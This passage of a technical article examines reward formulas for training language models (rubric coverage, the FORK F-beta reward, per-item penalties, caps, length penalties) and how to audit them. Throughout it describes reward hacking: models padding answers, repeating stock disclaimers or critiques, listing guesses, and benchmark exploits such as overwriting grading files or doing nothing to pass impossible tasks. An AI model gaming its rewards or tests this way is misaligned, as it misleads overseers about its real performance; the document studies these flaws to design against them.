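Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these rubrics with two graders and checked both against a panel of three stronger models. With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited points early in medical training and 65% later. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better grader therefore prevents much of the hacking that relies on grading errors.

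It doesn't fix the formula. The panel also compared the untrained model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the stronger grader. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When it judged overall quality without seeing the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Its average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
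| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Over the same training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The largest gain was on points that ask for a safety disclaimer, which a model can meet with a stock sentence. The share of these points met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

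As answers to a given question met more rubric points, they contained more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The panel's instructions tie the correctness rating to the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower rating. The lower rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each statement became less reliable, though a reader who acts on the answer still has more errors to worry about.

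Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split between two graders. In a medical training run, the training grader's score rose to 72%, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. To keep the same stock phrase from earning credit every time, they leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. With about half the rubric left out, the stronger grader's score for an 8-billion-parameter model late in training was 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science questions. But the remaining part of the rubric is still mostly a list of things to include, so this method doesn't penalize unnecessary sentences.

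### How FORK decides which sentences count

FORK, the F-beta reward from *Eat Your Precision*, does give them a cost. It treats each sentence of the answer as a selected item. A grader model makes the judgments in these steps:

1. It splits the answer into units of about one sentence each. It keeps the original wording, apart from small changes such as replacing a pronoun with a name, and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
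2. It marks which rubric points the answer meets, which gives recall. For each point met, it lists the sentences responsible.
3. Each of these points has one credit, which its sentences share equally. If four sentences supply the same point, each gets 0.25. A sentence's total credit is the sum of its shares from all the points.
4. The grader chooses a threshold for this particular answer, and sentences with less credit count as unnecessary. A question that calls for a list can justify a low threshold, because its points naturally spread over many sentences. A sentence with no credit is never necessary.
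5. The grader checks whether each sentence is factually correct. If a sentence makes several claims and one is wrong, the whole sentence fails.
6. Precision is the number of sentences that are both necessary and correct, divided by the number of all sentences.

In step 4, after choosing the threshold, the grader also removes any sentence that only repeats an earlier necessary one. This instruction to the grader appears in the paper's appendix but not in the main text.

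A small example shows why this matters. Someone asks whether allergies cause coughing and what to take for it. The rubric has three points of equal weight: (1) allergies can cause a cough, (2) an antihistamine may help, and (3) see a doctor if the cough lasts more than eight weeks. The model writes five sentences:

| Sentence | Point | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
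| A. Yes, allergies can cause a cough. | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B. An antihistamine such as cetirizine may relieve it. | 2 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| C. Antihistamines often help with this kind of cough. | 2 | 0.5 | No, repeats B | Yes |
| D. See a doctor if it lasts over eight weeks, as only an infection lasts that long. | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| E. Pollen is a fine powder that plants produce. | None | 0 | No | Yes |

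B and C each have a credit of 0.5, so any threshold on credit alone keeps both or drops both, but the answer needs one of them. The check for repeats keeps B and removes C.

The answer meets all three points, so its recall is 1. Only A and B count toward precision, so precision is 2/5, or 0.4, and F1 is 0.57. Deleting C would raise F1 to 0.67, deleting E as well would raise it to 0.8, and also removing the false clause from D would raise it to 1. The coverage reward is 1 for all four versions.

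Recall here counts rubric points and precision counts sentences, so they no longer share a numerator, and the inclusion threshold derived earlier no longer holds exactly. But a sentence that contributes to no point always lowers precision, a penalty the coverage reward lacked.

### Results on medical questions

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with several other rewards on RubricHub's medical questions. GPT-5.4 graded the results, judging each sentence's necessity directly instead of using credits, so the test doesn't just repeat the training measure. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

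| Training reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) | Length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage with two added points | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| F1 with direct judgments of each sentence | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 4,312 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

Training on coverage made the answers nearly four times as long. The average answer was 9,195 characters, probably close to the limit of 2,000 tokens, much as the chemistry model used up its turns. In one example, the model answered a question about coughing, signed off as "Qwen", and then answered the question again at greater length, more than once.

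FORK kept about three quarters of the gain in recall, with answers less than half as long. GPT-5.4 rated them as more complete than the coverage-trained model's answers (5.73 compared with 5.34 out of 7), perhaps because the padding hid useful content. Training with FORK didn't improve the model's factual correctness, though, which was rated 4.81, compared with 4.90 for the untrained model and 3.77 for the coverage-trained one.

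The abstract of *Eat Your Precision* compares FORK's 68.0% win rate with 10.6%, which is the win rate of OnlineRubrics, a method that adds points to the rubric during training. The plain coverage reward's win rate was lower still, at 3.1%. Win rates also depend on the judge's instructions, since the 84.8% reported earlier for β = 1 came from the same comparison with a different prompt.

The coverage reward did less damage on science questions. The model trained on it won 38.6% of comparisons with the untrained model, and its answers averaged 4,453 characters. FORK with β = 1.25 won 61.5%.

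### Why two more rubric points barely helped

An alternative to FORK is to add the missing requirements to the rubric. Ryu and colleagues added two points, one requiring every part of the answer to be needed and the other requiring every claim to be correct. The win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%.

One reason is that two points have little weight in a long rubric. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified average about 26 points per question. If all points have equal weight, a concise, accurate answer that meets 10 of the 26 and both extra points scores 12/28, or 0.43. A padded answer that meets 13 of the 26 but neither extra point scores 13/28, or 0.46. If the concise answer has a precision of 0.9 and the padded one 0.25, F1 reverses the order, with scores of 0.54 and 0.33.

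Weight can't be the full explanation, because Ryu and colleagues also raised the weights of the points about what to avoid, and precision was 24.2%, even lower than with plain coverage. Adding a rubric's points together can't be the full explanation either, since the plain average of recall and precision is also a sum and, as the previous section showed, it didn't reward padding.

A more likely cause is that each rubric point is scored once for the whole answer. If an answer has 40 unnecessary sentences, deleting ten of them doesn't raise its reward, because the answer still fails the requirement that every part be needed. If all 16 outputs in a GRPO group fail this requirement, it has no effect on which outputs training favors. A precision score computed sentence by sentence rises with each unnecessary sentence the model leaves out.

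The fourth row of the table supports this explanation. For that reward, the grader judges the same two qualities, necessity and correctness, but for each sentence separately, and F1 combines the resulting precision with recall. The win rate was 44.0%, though the change to F1 may account for part of the gain. When Ryu and colleagues used whole lines of text as units instead of sentences, the answers grew to 5,775 characters and the win rate fell to 37.8%. A line can contain several sentences, so a line that passes can include more padding.

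*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the sum. In its main experiment, training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised coverage from 26.6% to 32.1%, but the model's score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

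In that study, shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not help them meet the physicians' criteria. Giving credit for a group of rubric points only when an answer met all of them recovered about a third of the loss. A precision term wouldn't fix this problem, because FORK's recall is still a weighted sum in which several minor points can make up for missing a vital one. A medical reward may therefore need both grouped points to discourage missing advice and a precision term to discourage padding. Even the full version of the grouped reward reached only 36.8% on the physicians' criteria, well below the untrained model.

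### The grader's judgments of necessity

FORK's least reliable step is deciding which sentences are necessary. To choose a training grader, Ryu and colleagues compared five models with the majority verdict of three stronger ones on 40 answers. The model they chose, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a correlation of 0.703 with the stronger models on factual correctness, but only 0.534 on necessity when asked about it directly. The best candidate on necessity reached 0.575.

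The credit system replaces that broad question with narrower ones, such as which sentences supply a given point. The grader's choices of threshold had a correlation of 0.760 with those of the stronger models. The researchers then tested the labels by deleting sentences from 40 answers, starting with those labeled unnecessary, and measuring recall. With the credit system, recall hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone, whereas with direct judgments it fell gradually from the start.

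This test favors the credit system because it counts a sentence as necessary if the rubric rewards it, and the credits come from the same rubric. The test can't show whether a reader would miss the deleted sentences. The system had labeled 51% of the sentences unnecessary, so some of its mistakes may be in the last 11 percentage points.

Gaps in the rubric do more harm when the reward includes precision. If a rubric omits a useful warning about a drug, a coverage reward gives the model no credit for including it, whereas FORK lowers the model's precision for including it. Missing items in a gold set cause the same problem. There is no sign that training with FORK made the medical answers less safe, as GPT-5.4 gave them an average safety rating of 6.06, compared with 5.46 before training. However, a rare warning could disappear without changing the average much.

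### Claim-level rewards for clinical notes and video captions

Other designers split text into claims, which are single statements a grader can check, and count a claim as precise if evidence supports it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses this definition to evaluate long answers. The definition penalizes false statements but not true, unnecessary ones.

Rewarding only this kind of precision encourages short answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a version that adds terms for detail and relevance to prevent this. These terms are hard to balance with precision. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran one such method at a smaller scale. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a second test, about a tenth of the published gains, while the amount of detail fell.

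In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes, using F1, which combines claim precision and recall, as the reward. GPT-4o extracts a list of reference claims from the conversation. Recall is the share of these claims that the note contains, and precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports.

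A model can get a perfect score on this F1 by copying out the entire conversation. Recall would be 1 because the copy would include every reference claim, and precision would be 1 because the conversation would support everything in the copy. Selecting everything is again optimal, because the measure counts every supported claim as worth including.

The model didn't do this in practice. Precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%, and GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes for brevity more often than the untrained model's. The model probably stayed far from copying because it already wrote notes in the standard format and its prompt asked for that format, but longer training could raise the risk.

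In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a grader checks each claim in a caption against the video, then looks for a match in a reference caption. A true claim gets full credit toward precision if it has a match and half credit if it doesn't, because a reference caption never describes everything in a video. An unsupported claim gets no credit.

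True details missing from the reference can also raise recall, but only up to a cap. Suppose the reference has 10 claims and a caption matches 6, for a recall of 0.6 before extra details are counted. If the caption adds 20 other true details, each worth half a claim in both the numerator and the denominator, uncapped recall rises to 16/20, or 0.8. The cap limits the number of extra details counted to the number of reference claims the caption missed, here 4, which gives 8/12, or 0.67. Without the cap, the captioner learned to add correct but redundant details.

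Gao and colleagues combine the two measures in a weighted average, with 0.7 on precision, and subtract a penalty for excess length. Results on DREAM-1K, a test of video descriptions, were:

| Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.37 | 38.75 | 34.67 |
| Recall only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 38.06 |
| Precision only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 38.38 |
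| Full reward | 48.21 | 36.26 | 41.39 |

Training on recall alone even improved the captioner's precision. One possible reason is that this recall measure counts a claim only if the video supports it, and the cap limits the reward from padding. The full reward's higher performance is harder to interpret, because the single-measure versions lacked the length penalty and each result comes from one run.

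The three rewards differ most in how they treat a true statement that the reference or rubric doesn't ask for:

| Reward | Item | Credit toward precision for a true but unrequested item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jhaveri and colleagues, clinical notes | Claim | Full |
| Gao and colleagues, video captions | Claim | Half |
| *Eat Your Precision*, medical answers | Sentence | None |

Giving full credit to true statements that the rubric doesn't list means that padding a caption with them goes unpenalized. Giving them no credit penalizes padding most, but also penalizes useful content that the rubric's author forgot. Half credit penalizes that content less, but still rewards padding when a caption's precision is below 0.5, because each added true detail raises the precision.

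## Penalties, caps and other ways to charge for extra items

Besides F-beta, designers can discourage a model from selecting too much by subtracting a penalty for each item, capping the number of items, penalizing length or using another measure of overlap. These options differ in the inclusion threshold, which under F-beta is F / (1 + β²).

### A fixed cost per item

Suppose the reward is recall minus a cost λ for each selected item. An item with probability q of being gold adds q / |G| to expected recall, so selecting it pays only if q is greater than λ × |G|. With λ = 0.02, the thresholds are:

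| Gold items | Threshold for q |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1 |

Recall divides one point among all the gold items, while the penalty λ for each selected item stays the same. The same λ is therefore lenient for a question with one gold item and strict for a question with 20. If a question has more than 50 gold items, selecting an item lowers the reward even when that item is certain to be gold, so the best selection is empty.

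If the reward gives a fixed credit for each gold item, instead of recall, and a fixed penalty for each wrong one, the threshold for selecting an item doesn't depend on how many gold items there are. *SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward for a search model that sees short previews of five documents after each search and chooses which to open in full. The model earns 0.15 for each gold document it opens and loses 0.05 for each wrong one. Opening a document therefore raises the expected reward if 0.15q > 0.05(1 − q), or q > 0.25, where q is the probability that the document is gold.

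If the final answer is wrong, the model also loses 0.15 for each gold document that appeared in a preview but wasn't opened. In that case, opening a gold document is worth 0.30 more than leaving it closed, and the threshold falls to about 0.14. On one of the two training datasets, documents that contain the answer but aren't labeled as evidence bring neither a reward nor a penalty, which protects the model from some of the gaps in the labels.

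At the start of this training, 32% to 35% of the documents the model opened were gold, which is above the 25% threshold, so opening documents already paid on average. The model first opened more of them, going from 1.30 to 2.34 per question, and then became more selective:

| Stage of training | Share of visible gold documents opened (%) | Precision (%) | Documents opened per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
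| Start | 32 and 42 | 32 and 35 | 1.30 |
| Updates 91–110 | 74 and 81 | – | 2.34 |
| Updates 426–450 | 74 and 88 | 43 and 46 | 2.12 |

The paired figures are for the two datasets. Liu and colleagues also rewarded correct answers and didn't test the selection reward separately, so their run shows that this kind of reward can work but doesn't show whether it works better than F-beta.

If a model can't tell the 50 passages in the example apart, it does best under F-beta by selecting them all. With a fixed threshold of 25%, it does best by selecting none, because each passage has only an 8% chance of being gold. GRPO gets no signal if every output in a group is empty. Liu and colleagues avoided this by first training their model on 900 worked examples.

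Per-item penalties can also add up to a very large deduction. With λ = 0.02 and a pool of 500 passages, Everything earns 1 − 10 = −9. In a GRPO group with Careful, One safe pick and Exact, this score raises the standard deviation so much that the other three outputs get almost the same advantage. Exact gets +0.65 and One safe pick gets +0.49, whereas under F1 they would get +1.33 and −0.33. Limiting the total deduction helps, and Liu and colleagues keep their selection reward between −0.6 and 0.6.

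### Capping the number of items

If a model is rewarded for recall alone and can select at most k items, it still does best to select the k items most likely to be correct, even when some of them are probably wrong. With a cap of five, a model that selects five items can't exceed 0.2 precision on a question with one gold item. On a question with 20 gold items, the same cap limits recall to 0.25.

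A limit on the average number of items is more flexible. *Set-valued classification* (2021), an overview of methods that predict several candidate labels for each input, points out that always choosing k labels is one way to meet an average limit of k. The best policy under that limit therefore makes no more errors than always choosing k. Suppose the most likely labels for one input have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, and those for another have 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Choosing two labels for each input includes the right one 79% of the time on average. Choosing one for the first and three for the second also uses four labels, but includes the right one 92.5% of the time.

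The best policy under an average limit again uses a threshold, which is the same for every input and set so that the average selection size meets the limit. In reinforcement learning, a designer could approximate this policy by raising the penalty per item when selections are too long on average and lowering it when they are too short.

The choice of cap also affects how much a model can learn from the reward. In *AFMRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short lists of product attributes, such as material and style, from a product's picture and title. A separate, fixed search model uses these attributes to look for other listings of the same product. The reward is Recall@k, the share of matching listings that appear among the first k results. The cap is on the search results, so the model can't raise its reward just by returning more listings.

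With k = 10, most outputs earned too little for the reward to be informative, and with k = 100, too many earned nearly the maximum. Setting k = 50 gave the best spread of rewards. Although the reward was based on the first 50 results, training also raised the share of matches found by the first result from 52.42% to 54.28%.

Nothing in the reward directly limits the length of the attribute list, yet the lists became shorter during training. Zhang and colleagues explain that irrelevant attributes made the search worse. Because the search used the model's list as input, padding the list lowered the reward even without an explicit penalty.

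They also tried precision among the first k results as the reward, but training failed to converge at k = 100. This is puzzling because, with a fixed k, the precision for a given product is its recall times a constant, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel. The fixed reward of −0.1 for badly formatted output may explain the failure. If a product has two matching listings, precision among 100 results is at most 0.02, so the format penalty is five times the most the model can gain by searching better.

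### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index divides the number of items that are both selected and gold by the number that are either:

J = |Z ∩ G| / |Z ∪ G|

The index for Everything equals the base rate, which is 0.08 in the example. Careful selects three gold passages and two others and misses one gold passage, so its index is 3/6, or 0.5.

For a single selection, the Jaccard index J equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures rank selections for the same question in the same order. *Understanding the Impact of Evaluation Metrics in Kinetic Models for Consensus-based Segmentation* (2024) notes that the Jaccard index is lower than F1 by up to 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. The thresholds for including a passage are also close. Careful should add a sixth passage if its chance of being gold is above 0.30 under the Jaccard index, or above 0.33 under F1.

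The measures can disagree once a designer averages over questions. Compare a policy that is always like Careful with one that is like Exact on 40% of questions and like One safe pick on the rest:

| Policy | Average F1 | Average Jaccard index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always Careful | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| Exact 40%, One safe pick 60% | 0.640 | 0.55 |

The Jaccard index favors a model that is sometimes perfect over one that is consistently fairly good, while F1 does the opposite. Switching from F1 to the Jaccard index shifts GRPO's advantages in the same direction. In the earlier group with all four policies, Careful's advantage falls from +0.36 to +0.12, and Exact's rises from +1.41 to +1.56.

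Improving F1 usually improves the Jaccard index, and vice versa. In medical imaging, F1 is called the Dice score. *Optimizing the Dice Score and Jaccard Index for Medical Image Segmentation* (2019) proves that minimizing the average loss on either measure minimizes an upper bound on the loss for the other. F1 is easier to analyze, because when *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) discussed the problem, nobody had a simple formula for the selection with the highest expected Jaccard index. The Jaccard index also has no β, so a designer who cares more about misses than extras has little reason to choose it.

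### MaskSearch and the length it left free

When the output is text, some designers penalize its length instead of counting items. *MaskSearch* shows how much extra text such a penalty can still allow. Its researchers trained models to search the web and answer questions, and compared three rewards for the final answer on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The first was recall by word, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The second subtracted a penalty from this recall:

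0.2 × min(max(log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)), 0), 4)

For the third, a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored the whole answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not.

The penalty starts when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. It then rises by 0.2 with each doubling of length, up to a maximum of 0.8. If the reference is "Ang Lee", the model can list eight two-word names without a penalty and score 1 if Ang Lee is among them. That answer's word-level F1 would be 0.22. Once the penalty applies, doubling the list still raises the expected reward if it raises expected recall by more than 0.2. Even an endless answer scores 0.2 if it contains the right name, which is more than a short wrong answer scores.

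The model trained on recall alone added a lot of irrelevant information. Adding the penalty made answers much shorter, but the model still listed candidate answers within the length allowed without penalty. The judge-based reward beat plain recall by 34.71 points and the penalized version by 19.48.

The judge's instructions explain much of this. They classify an answer that lists several alternatives as incorrect, and include the example of a list of Barack Obama's children that contains the right names but also "Susan" and "Einstein". A model therefore does best by giving only the most likely answer. A judge without that instruction might accept any list that contains the right name, which would make its score another coverage reward.

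The size of the gap is less certain because the evaluation also used a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters. This was apparently the same model that gave the reward, so the evaluation favored the model trained on its scores. The experiment does show that a weak length penalty can shorten answers without stopping the model from guessing. None of the three rewards was F1, so the results aren't evidence that a judge is better than a precision term.

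*Read Before You Use* (2026), a paper on visual memory in models that process images and text, uses a stricter penalty. It starts at twice the reference length, rises in a straight line and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at four times the reference length:

| Answer length ÷ reference length | Deduction in *MaskSearch* | Deduction in *Read Before You Use* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
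| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 128 or more | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The stricter penalty also has a weaker incentive to offset, because *Read Before You Use* subtracts it from a judge's correctness score, not from recall. Adding names to an answer doesn't automatically raise that score.

A length penalty can't distinguish padding from useful text. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that reasons before suggesting a search query, points out that a short output may be concise or a popular guess made without using the input, while a long one may be repetitive or contain a necessary step. Rewarding a target length is no better, since the model can reach it by repeating itself. A penalty based on the reference length at least varies with the question, but it relies on the reference being about as long as a good answer should be.

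### Free synonyms in AffectGPT-RL

The model in *AffectGPT-RL*, which watches a video and names the emotions a person shows, listed too many words even though its reward, F1, already included precision. Before counting, the scoring program merges forms of the same word, then synonyms, then words from the same part of an "emotion wheel", a diagram that groups related emotions. An extra word therefore lowers precision only if it belongs to a new, wrong group. If the correct words are "happy" and "surprised", the answer "happy, joyful, cheerful, surprised" can still score 1, because the first three words count as one.

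To fix this, the researchers multiplied the F1 by a factor based on the raw number of words. Let n be the number of words the model lists and m the number of gold words. The factor is 1 when n is at most m. Otherwise it is one of these:

| Factor | Formula | m = 4, n = 5 | m = 4, n = 8 | m = 4, n = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| P2 | m / n | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
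| P3 | log m / log n | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. On a test set of 532 videos, the average scores over three runs were 67.74 with P1, 68.05 with P2 and 68.00 with P3. A single run without a penalty scored 68.39, and a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84. The penalties therefore kept most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The test ignores synonyms, so it can't measure the benefit of shorter lists. The researchers advise against P1 because it caused what they call reward degradation. The difference between P2 and P3 is too small to matter.

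P3 has a flaw. It is the mildest penalty when there are four gold words but the harshest when there is only one. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so any answer with two or more words then gets a reward of zero, whereas P1 and P2 would still give a two-word answer half its F1.

A precision term penalizes only what the grader counts as a separate item. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model trained on F1 repeated identical critiques, so the researchers kept their formula but told the grader to check for repeated arguments first. That approach suits text, where a program can't easily count distinct points. For a list of words, it is simpler to count every entry in the raw list.

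### Context-Picker's two stages

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Picker*, combine a cost per item with a cap, and tie both to the size of the gold set. Their model chooses which retrieved passages to give to a second model, which writes the answer. Where a dataset has no labeled evidence, they build the gold set by elimination. They start with passages that are enough to answer the question, remove one at a time, and leave it out if a model can still answer correctly. They stop when every remaining passage is needed. (If two passages state the same fact, only one ends up in the gold set, and a model that picks the other is charged for both a miss and an extra.)

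The cap is L = |G| + a margin. If the selection has at most L passages, the reward is

recall − γ × (|Z| − |G|) / L

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A longer selection earns 0 and a badly formatted one earns −1. Below the cap, another passage is worth adding if q is greater than γ × |G| / L. This threshold can't exceed γ, so a large gold set doesn't make the reward impossibly strict, as it can with a fixed λ.

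Training has two stages that differ in the margin. The first uses a wide margin, so that the model learns to find all the evidence even if it picks some extra passages. The second uses a narrow margin, so that it learns to drop them. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the margin falls from 4 passages to 1. In the example with four gold passages, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the rewards are:

| Selection | Stage one (L = 8) | Stage two (L = 5) |
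| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 1 | 1 |
| All four gold passages and three others | 0.81 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| One safe pick | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 |

In stage one, a complete selection with three extra passages beats Careful. In stage two it earns nothing, less than One safe pick.

As the last rows show, the penalty in the published formula becomes negative when a selection has fewer passages than the gold set. A negative penalty adds to the reward, so even an empty selection scores above zero. Zhu and colleagues describe the term as a penalty for selecting too many passages, and may have handled short selections differently in practice.

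The second stage improved the accuracy of the final answers on four of five datasets:

| Dataset | After stage one (%) | After stage two (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo (long conversations) | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| HotpotQA | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| 2WikiMQA | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| MuSiQue | 47.6 | 52.2 |
| MultiFieldQA | 87.3 | 82.5 |

The exception is MultiFieldQA, which has many simple factual questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra passages do little harm there, and that the narrow margin sometimes removed helpful ones.

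Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on LoCoMo with parts removed. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.0% without the penalty for extra passages, and to 64.1% without the short explanation that the model writes for its choices. Skipping stage one lowered accuracy the most, to 56.5%, although the final reward was the same. The model settled on selecting too few passages. They explain that longer selections were penalized immediately, while short ones rarely contained all the evidence, so the model seldom saw the benefit of finding everything. If the bonus for short selections was active, it would have made this worse.

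This result matters for any strict reward, including F-beta with a small β, because a model that can't yet find the gold items can learn to avoid extras long before it learns to find evidence. Remedies include starting with a lenient reward and, as Liu and colleagues did, first training the model to imitate worked examples.

### Choosing between them

The threshold for adding an item depends on different things under each reward:

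| Reward | An item is worth adding if |
| --- | --- |
| F-beta | q > F / (1 + β²) |
| Recall minus λ per item | q > λ × \|G\| |
| Credit a per gold item, cost b per wrong item | q > b / (a + b) |
| Recall with a cap of k | it is among the k likeliest |
| Recall with a free length allowance | it fits within the allowance and q > 0 |

F-beta needs a complete gold set, because |G| appears in its formula. In an open-web search, a grader may be able to judge each document the model opens, but nobody knows how many relevant documents exist. A fixed credit and penalty per document still works there. If the gold set is complete but its size varies a lot between questions, F-beta is safer than recall minus a fixed λ.

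The choice of method also depends on how much harm an extra item does. If each extra does a known amount of harm, such as adding a fee for a tool call, a per-item penalty can match it directly. If extras do almost no harm until they no longer fit into the next model's input, a cap suits the problem better. F-beta suits cases in between, where a good selection can include a few extras but the designer can't quantify the harm from each one.

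A program can apply any of these formulas when the labels are exact. When a judge model grades correctness instead, one verdict on the whole answer is enough for short factual questions, provided the judge rejects lists of guesses. For longer answers, the judge has to assess each claim or sentence separately, as FORK's grader does. A mild length penalty can supplement either kind of grading, but the length allowed before the penalty starts should be too short to fit a second guess.

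## Checking a balanced reward for the shortcuts that remain

Skalse and colleagues proved that no useful reward formula is safe against every possible policy, so a designer has to look for the shortcuts that a particular reward leaves open. Some are easy to find before training by scoring a few hand-written selections, but others appear only in the training logs.

### Scoring trivial policies before training

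A trivial policy is a fixed rule that takes little or no skill, such as selecting everything or nothing. The designer compares its score with that of a competent selection, using the exact code that will compute the reward, because a bug in the code may not be visible in the formula.

The table does this for the example with 50 passages, 4 of them gold. For the first column of scores, the code removes duplicates before computing F1. For the second, it computes precision as the share of list entries that are gold, so every repeat of a gold passage counts as another hit.

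| Submitted list | F1, duplicates removed | F1, repeats count as hits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| One safe pick | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Everything | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Everything, each passage ten times | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Five random picks (average) | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, with its three correct picks ten times each | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Everything, plus one gold passage another 150 times | 0.148 | 0.870 |

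The test has to repeat only the correct picks, because repeating every passage equally leaves precision at 0.08 and doesn't reveal the bug. In the last row, a model that recognizes a single gold passage selects the whole pool, includes 150 copies of that passage to offset the wrong picks, and scores higher than Careful. The bug brings back the shortcut that the precision term was meant to remove.

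The table includes Exact as a check on the code and the labels. If Exact scores less than 1, one of them is wrong. The designer should also compare scores question by question, since Everything can score worse on average and still score best on questions with small pools.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that some popular benchmarks fail tests like these. One of them, τ-bench, measures how well an agent handles customer requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on this section, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. A few other tasks accept any response that contains a certain piece of text from the database, so an agent can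 pass them by printing the entire database.

For written answers, the trivial policies should include giving a very short answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of machine-generated rubrics, the answers "3" and "Yes" each scored 100 where the baseline answer scored 10.

If the model can edit files, one of the test policies should try to replace the grading files. SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the contents without the password and score 100% without solving any tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each submission in a separate environment, which reduced this risk. It also describes deleting later entries from each project's history because they could have revealed the solution.

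A shortcut is a flaw even if current models don't use it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) makes this argument about benchmarks and recommends a new audit whenever the scoring rule changes.

### A benchmark that gave full marks for a whole code repository

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a scoring rule that would have failed the first of these tests. Jarmak's tool CodeProbe scores coding agents on tasks drawn from existing code repositories. Its scorer once included a recall-type reward that gave a perfect 1.0 to an agent that returned the entire repository. The flaw was found and the reward was removed the next day. CodeProbe now uses F1 by default, and uses recall only for tasks where someone turns it on.

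Jarmak calls this score a reward, but there is no sign that anyone trained a model on it. CodeProbe compares finished agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and its documentation, *codeprobe*, describes no training. Jarmak also doesn't report any agent returning a whole repository, and offers the case as an illustration rather than as evidence. The example shows how easily such a rule can get into working software, but not what a model trained on it would learn.

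### Repeated items

The model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* learned one shortcut when rewarded for recall and another when rewarded for F1. It reads two answers to a question, writes a critique and picks the better answer. Rewarding only the right pick teaches the model little about critiques, because a guess is right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct picks. The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same arguments as a human critique, and a grader model counted the matches.

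Recall was a bad reward even though it measured existing critiques well. Before training, it looked like the best measure. On 49 critiques the researchers had labeled by hand, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and every argument counted, recall separated good critiques from bad with 94% accuracy, compared with 86% for F1. But a model trained on recall wrote far too many critiques.

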